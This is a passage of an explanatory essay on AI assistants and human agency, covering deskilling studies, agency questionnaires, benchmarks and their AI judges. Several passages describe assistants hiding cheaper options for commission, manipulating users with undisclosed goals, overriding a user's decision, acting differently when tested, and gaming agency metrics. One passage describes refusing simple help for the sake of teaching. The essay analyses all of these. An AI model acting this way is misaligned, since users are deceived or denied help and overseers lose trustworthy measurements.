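*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 bowel examinations before, during and after they used an AI that points out growths called polyps. Sánchez describes an earlier study that compared doctors' unaided performance before and after their clinics introduced such a system. The table shows how people performed without AI in all these studies.

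| Unaided performance | After using AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions solved (Liu and colleagues, second experiment) | 71% | 77%, people who never had AI |
| Reading questions solved (Liu and colleagues) | 76% | 89%, people who never had AI |
| Test answers correct a week later (Contractor and Reyes) | about 54% | 50%, students who never had AI |
| Examinations finding a polyp of 5 mm or more, less experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 36.3% | 31.9%, same doctors before AI |
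| The same, experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 27.2% | 28.3%, same doctors before AI |
| Examinations finding an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous (reported by Sánchez) | 22.4% | 28.4%, before AI |

The medical evidence is inconclusive. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is worrying, but other things may also have changed in those clinics. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change once they allowed for differences between patients. But their study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

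The educational studies conflict, perhaps partly because of how people used the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right. Contractor and Reyes paid students partly by results and gave everyone the same amount of time, and most of those who used the AI worked with it instead of having it write for them. Even so, the study's result after a week could be due to chance.

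People who ask for answers may differ from those who ask for hints, so experiments that control how people use the AI provide better evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students. Those given unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than other students in mathematics practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI in different ways. In four of them, encouraging learners to work with the AI rather than hand the work over to it improved their later test scores.

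A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students is consistent with this, though it wasn't a randomised experiment. After the students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell, mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. But AI doesn't generally make people worse at learning. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 experiments, although many of the experiments tested systems that researchers had designed for teaching. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm to adults once they no longer had the AI, and modest gains for those with less education.

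Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people miss doing long division, for example. It matters more when people need the skill to judge the AI. If the junior doctor lost the ability to diagnose the ten X-rays that only she got right, the best possible result for the pair would fall from 90 to 80, which the AI achieves alone. She could then no longer improve on the AI's answers, and would have no good reason to reject them.

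### Whose payoffs, and which options?

These studies used questions with known answers, but many of the decisions people bring to an assistant have none. In the umbrella example, the right choice depends on how much someone minds getting wet. The woman should take her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three, while someone who would lose only 20 points by getting wet should take one only when the chance is above 71 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, she should take an umbrella and the other person should not. A system that used the same payoffs for both would wrongly count one of those choices as a mistake.

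Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing AIs across a wide range of payoffs. If one AI's information is more useful under all of them, a developer can choose it without knowing what users value. But a system still needs a person's own payoffs to grade their decision. If it asks for them, it must again decide which of the person's wishes to trust, even if it relies on what the person endorses on reflection.

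Some choices have no correct answer that a developer could look up later. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't compare their life with the one they would otherwise have had, and parenthood may change what they value. The six requirements still apply, since the couple can discuss what they want and find out what childcare costs. But a system that was rewarded for covering all six might ask them many questions and give them little help with the decision.

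Even when it is possible to tell whether someone decided well, the answer may come too late. Someone who chooses a pension at 30 will find out at 70 how well it served them, and no company will wait that long to train its next model. Developers would have to use a proxy, such as how confident users feel a week later, but a persuasive assistant can raise confidence without improving decisions.

The most serious flaw in the calculation may be that it ignores options people never see. If a travel assistant shows three hotels that pay it commission, and the user picks the best of the three, her decision gets full marks. A cheaper and quieter hotel next door doesn't count because it was never among her choices. The checklist would catch this failure under "creative alternatives", but only if someone thought to look beyond the three hotels. A developer could have independent researchers search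 for better options in a sample of cases and deduct points when the assistant had missed or hidden them.

### Is it paternalistic to care how people decide?

Judging an AI by its users' decisions requires someone to judge those decisions, which critics could reasonably call paternalistic. People are entitled to choose a holiday on a whim or ignore good medical advice, and an assistant that made them fill in a table of trade-offs first would be patronising.

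Decision quality, properly understood, doesn't require this. For most holiday decisions, more effort soon stops being worthwhile, and the consultancy's scale allows for that. Developers can also judge the assistant by the information it gave people rather than by what they chose. If it clearly explained the risks of refusing an operation, it did its job even if the patient refused. *ComplLLM* uses this kind of reward, whereas a reward for the "right" final choice would encourage the assistant to keep pressing her.

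The charge is harder to answer when an assistant withholds help in order to teach. Liu and colleagues want AI to behave more like a good mentor, who knows when not to help. But a mentor's student has usually agreed to learn. Someone adding fractions to adjust a recipe hasn't, and refusing to give them the answer would be presumptuous and annoying.

It would be better to let people choose a teaching mode, as the programmer did by telling an assistant not to write complete code. Schools could reasonably make that choice for children. An adult who turns the mode on should be able to turn it off, after a reminder of why she chose it. She may then learn less statistics than she had hoped, but it was her decision to learn it.

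## How can one tell whether users have kept their agency?

An adult who turns off her assistant's teaching mode may have made a considered choice, or the assistant may have gradually made learning seem pointless. The app would record the same tap either way. To tell the difference, researchers can ask people how much control they feel they have, test how assistants behave, or follow people for long enough to see what they do.

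Many researchers have measured engagement instead of agency. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a search of papers from a conference on large-scale learning for work on learners' agency. The search found ten relevant studies, none of which measured agency separately. In one study, learners who had more choice and information in a Python course became more engaged and motivated but didn't learn more.

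### Asking people

Psychologists usually measure autonomy with questionnaires. Moradbakhti, Leichtmann and Mara (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use*, define it as "feeling control over one's own decisions and actions". Their scale has twelve statements, three of them about autonomy. They validated it in four studies with 821 people, on technologies ranging from a banking chatbot to a care robot. Validating a scale includes checking that answers to statements about the same thing correlate and that they predict the outcomes the theory implies.

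Scales can fail this check because of how their statements are worded. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education*, gave five scales to 320 students who used AI tools such as DeepSeek, and two performed poorly. One part scored 0.02 on a standard measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect. These two scales mixed positive and negative statements, and they worked much better with 189 other students after the researchers made every statement positive. However, a scale with only positive statements can't be used to detect people who agree with everything.

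Another set of scales, described in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction*, scores satisfaction and frustration separately and has separate questions about a product's interface, the task, the wider activity and the person's life. Someone might feel fully in control of a video app's buttons and still feel that she isn't choosing how she spends her evenings. Even a well-tested scale can be too broad to isolate the effect of a product. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Learning Engagement Among Medical Undergraduates* (2026) used one that measures autonomy in life generally, so a student's answers might depend more on her parents than on her chatbot.

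Questionnaires are the best way to find out whether people feel pushed, but they can't show whether people are right about how much control they have. Relying on them could also lead a company back to optimising for engagement. Moradbakhti and colleagues report that people whose psychological needs are satisfied are more willing to use a technology, and they suggest personalising products that score low on autonomy, because personalisation makes users feel more autonomous. A feed that predicted its users very well might make them feel more autonomous without giving them more control.

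*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that personalised AI reduced people's sense of autonomy when they wrote with it. It measured autonomy with statements such as "I had full control over the writing content."

### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers can compare felt control with actual control by varying which decisions people make themselves and asking how much control they feel. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), 43 students played a game of inflating balloons. In one condition, a machine told them which key to press and when. In another, they chose the moment and the machine chose only the key. The students rated their sense of agency after each balloon.

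Users' sense of control sometimes matches how the work is actually divided between them and the AI. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared an assistant that completed tasks automatically with one that guided people through the steps and let them choose which to automate. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the guiding assistant when using a spreadsheet, and 16 did when using a design program.

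Giving people a say can make them feel less in control. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) tested a tool that asked people questions to help them reply to emails. People reported less agency and control with it than when they wrote their own prompts or had no AI. Extra settings can also fail to make people feel more in control if they aren't sure how to use them, according to *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025).

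People may also feel in control only because they don't know what a system is trying to do, which makes the feeling poor evidence of agency. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", a chatbot with undisclosed goals for each conversation. When the researchers revealed those goals in interviews, some participants felt empowered, while others felt like puppets. The disclosure couldn't have changed how much influence participants had had over the earlier conversations, only how they saw it. Surveys should therefore ask about control again after telling people what the assistant was optimised for.

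Other experiments record what people do as well as how they feel. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 274 people for a charitable donation, ask them for money without giving a cause, or steer them towards a featured hotel. About half had first completed a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. Their odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI. If half the video group had been persuaded, about 37 per cent of the tutorial group would have been.

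People can have good reasons to donate, so resisting persuasion isn't the same as having agency. More encouragingly, among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are only weak evidence that the tutorial helped people tell the requests apart.

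### Testing assistants with simulated users

A developer can test an assistant before anyone uses it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and tests models for six behaviours that should support it. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 good and varied ones. They sent these messages to 25 models, and OpenAI's o3 marked the replies.

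| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Faces a choice between an unusual value and an ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
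| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with ten points and loses points for each fault. In one test, a student wants help working out why a statistic keeps falling but doesn't want the explanation. One model explained it anyway and scored zero. Another suggested adding random variables to a small dataset to see what happened and scored ten.

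Sturgeon and colleagues describe overall support for users' agency as low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1 per cent and Meta's averaged 56.2. The test's design may partly explain this. The researchers used odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, because controversial ones might trigger a refusal. For example, a user might want to take the worse-paid of two jobs because the company's name is a palindrome. An assistant that argues for the better-paid job loses points, although many good friends would give the same advice.

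Anthropic's models also scored highest on leaving important decisions to users, with 59.5 per cent against 17.8 per cent for xAI's models. A general readiness to push back could explain both results. xAI's models showed the opposite pattern, doing well where a good reply mostly follows the user's instructions and worst where it most needs to resist them. The ranking therefore depends on how one weighs doing what people ask against protecting them from their own requests.

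The 25 models included some from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones weren't consistently better. The latest models asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones, but Anthropic's Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 per cent on social boundaries, compared with about 90 per cent for the best Claude 3.5 models.

*HumanAgencyBench* scores only single replies, so it can't show whether an assistant gives in under pressure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of up to six turns, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing users who persist and change tactics. It tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks, including *HumanAgencyBench*. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only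 53.1 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the weaknesses were concentrated in judgement and agency. The lowest-scoring benchmarks cover whether an assistant takes over people's planning, tells them what to do instead of informing them, or does their thinking for them. When the researchers grouped the criteria by subject, models showed the desired behaviour in 71.0 per cent of conversations about cognition and judgement, which is above average. Learning (45.9 per cent) and agency (56.0 per cent) were well below it. The weakness in agency therefore appears under both groupings, but the weakness in judgement appears only under the first.

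In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later said it had been too certain. The researchers describe the instruction as replacing the user's decision, which seems fair given how little information the model had about the user's life. But a person who asks for a blunt opinion, gets one and then argues with it hasn't necessarily lost any agency.

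Tests like these are good for comparing models under the same conditions, but they can't show how often the problems occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Above all, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge, passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more autonomous.

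### Do the AI judges agree with people?

To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark 900 replies, about five people to each reply. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 was closer to the average human score than most people were, but people agreed only weakly with one another.

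Other AI judges agreed more closely with o3 and with one another, at 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers suspect that they were more careful than the paid volunteers, but the AI judges may instead have all missed the same things.

*ImpactBench* checked its AI judge against 19 outside experts, and the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3 per cent of cases. This figure seems to rest on only 36 conversations, nine for each of four criteria. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion, and agreed least about whether an assistant had helped someone learn step by step. The experts judged the example conversations adequate tests in only 20 of 33 assessments.

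An AI judge can therefore apply a criterion about as well as people can, but agreement between judges doesn't show whether the criterion captures agency.

### When the measure becomes the target

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on autonomy and dependence to improve their models' training. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximise scores on their tests. The warning seems right, because the tests would be easy to game.

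Every message in the test of clarifying questions leaves out something crucial, so a model that always asked a question would do well. It would also ask needless questions of people who had already explained everything, and the email study suggests that this could make them feel less in control. In the learning test, users always want guidance without the answer, so a model trained on it might refuse to add up fractions for someone adjusting a recipe. An assistant could even more easily recite respect for autonomy, for example by telling users that the choice is entirely theirs after recommending the hotel that pays it commission.

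Developers could make the tests harder to game by pairing each one with a test that calls for the opposite behaviour. If one test rewards the model for asking about missing details, the other would include those details in the request and penalise the model for asking. To catch empty phrases, developers could delete the sentence about the user's choice from a reply and have the judge score it again. If the score falls even though the advice is the same, the judge is rewarding the phrase.

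Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a system that optimises a measure of this kind. It is designed to support people without making them dependent, and it scores possible replies with this formula:

Utility = autonomy support − dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models estimate these quantities on a scale from 1 to 5. For each message, a somewhat larger model writes five replies, including a more cautious one if the user seems vulnerable. The system then sends the reply with the highest utility. This raised average utility from 0.16 to 0.41. The table shows where the gain came from.

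| Quantity | Ordinary model | Selected replies | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.020 |
| Dependency risk | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.026 |
| Coercion risk | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

About four-fifths of the gain came from lower coercion scores, and autonomy support hardly changed. Less coercion would be valuable, but the result gives little evidence about whether the system helps people make their own decisions.

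The selected replies came from a model that hadn't been trained on the utility. Manir and Oates also trained a version on pairs of replies ranked by the utility. Its utility was 0.34, and its autonomy-support score was 3.793, almost the same as before training.

The same four models chose the replies and then graded them, so some improvement was almost inevitable. The test conversations were also synthetic, built from templates. The only human check used one person, who preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases. If that person had chosen at random, the new system would have done at least that well about 27 per cent of the time. Manir and Oates also tried ten real conversations, but only with the ordinary model. They have shown that a developer can optimise a measure labelled "autonomy", but not yet that doing so gives users more autonomy.

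### A more convincing study

People's behaviour over time is harder to fake. Alberts (2025) argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that designers should judge such products by what people can do after they stop using them. Someone may use a language app less because she now speaks to her neighbours in Portuguese. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Combodied Agents* that completing a task doesn't show what skill or judgement users retain after repeated use.

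Existing studies cover parts of this. The research on situational disempowerment examined real conversations but couldn't follow people afterwards, and the experiments that took AI away mostly tested skills that researchers had chosen. Measuring empowerment in bits would require a model of everything a person might do. A better study could combine the strengths of these approaches:

1. Before the study starts, each participant writes down a few goals and what would count as reaching them, such as holding a ten-minute conversation in Portuguese or deciding whether to change jobs. They also say which changes in themselves they would welcome.
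2. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of three versions of the same assistant or to a group without one. One version aims at approval, another leaves decisions to users, and the third aims at good decisions and learning.
3. Participants use their assistant for six months and regularly report how much control they feel they have.
4. The researchers then remove the assistants for a month. People who don't know which group each participant was in judge whether the participant has reached their goals and can still do what they learned.
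5. Finally, the researchers tell participants what their assistant was optimised for, and ask again about control and whether they endorse how they have changed.

If people with the approval-seeking assistant felt as free as the others but reached fewer of their own goals, questionnaires alone would not have revealed the harm. If the groups did not differ at all, critics would have to explain what loss of agency they meant.

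Such a study would be expensive, because the effects could be small and detecting them would take many participants. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, about the size of the average learning gain in earlier AI experiments. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, they need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people in each group. If 30 per cent drop out, they must recruit 560 per group, or 2,240 across the four groups. Paying each person for 20 hours at $12 an hour, the rate Fan and colleagues used, would cost about $540,000. Staff, independent judges and the training of three assistants would add a good deal more.

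Even then, the study could miss serious harm to a few people. If 2 per cent of users were especially vulnerable, a group of 392 would contain about eight of them, too few for reliable conclusions. An ethics committee might also exclude them, since researchers shouldn't knowingly give a vulnerable person an assistant that could exploit them. A six-month study also wouldn't show the effects over ten years, or how people's influence changes when their employer, bank and doctor all use the same assistant.

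A study that measures whether users reach goals they chose in advance can also mislead. Someone who planned to learn Portuguese might join a choir instead and be glad of it, and the study would count this as a failure. Letting users revise their goals would be fairer, but then an assistant could score better by persuading them to want something easier. Researchers could record both the original and revised goals, ask users why they changed them, and report the results for each set.

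Companies would probably have replaced the models by the time the results came out. The researchers would therefore need to repeat at least part of the study with a newer model to see whether the differences came from the objectives or from the particular assistants they had built.
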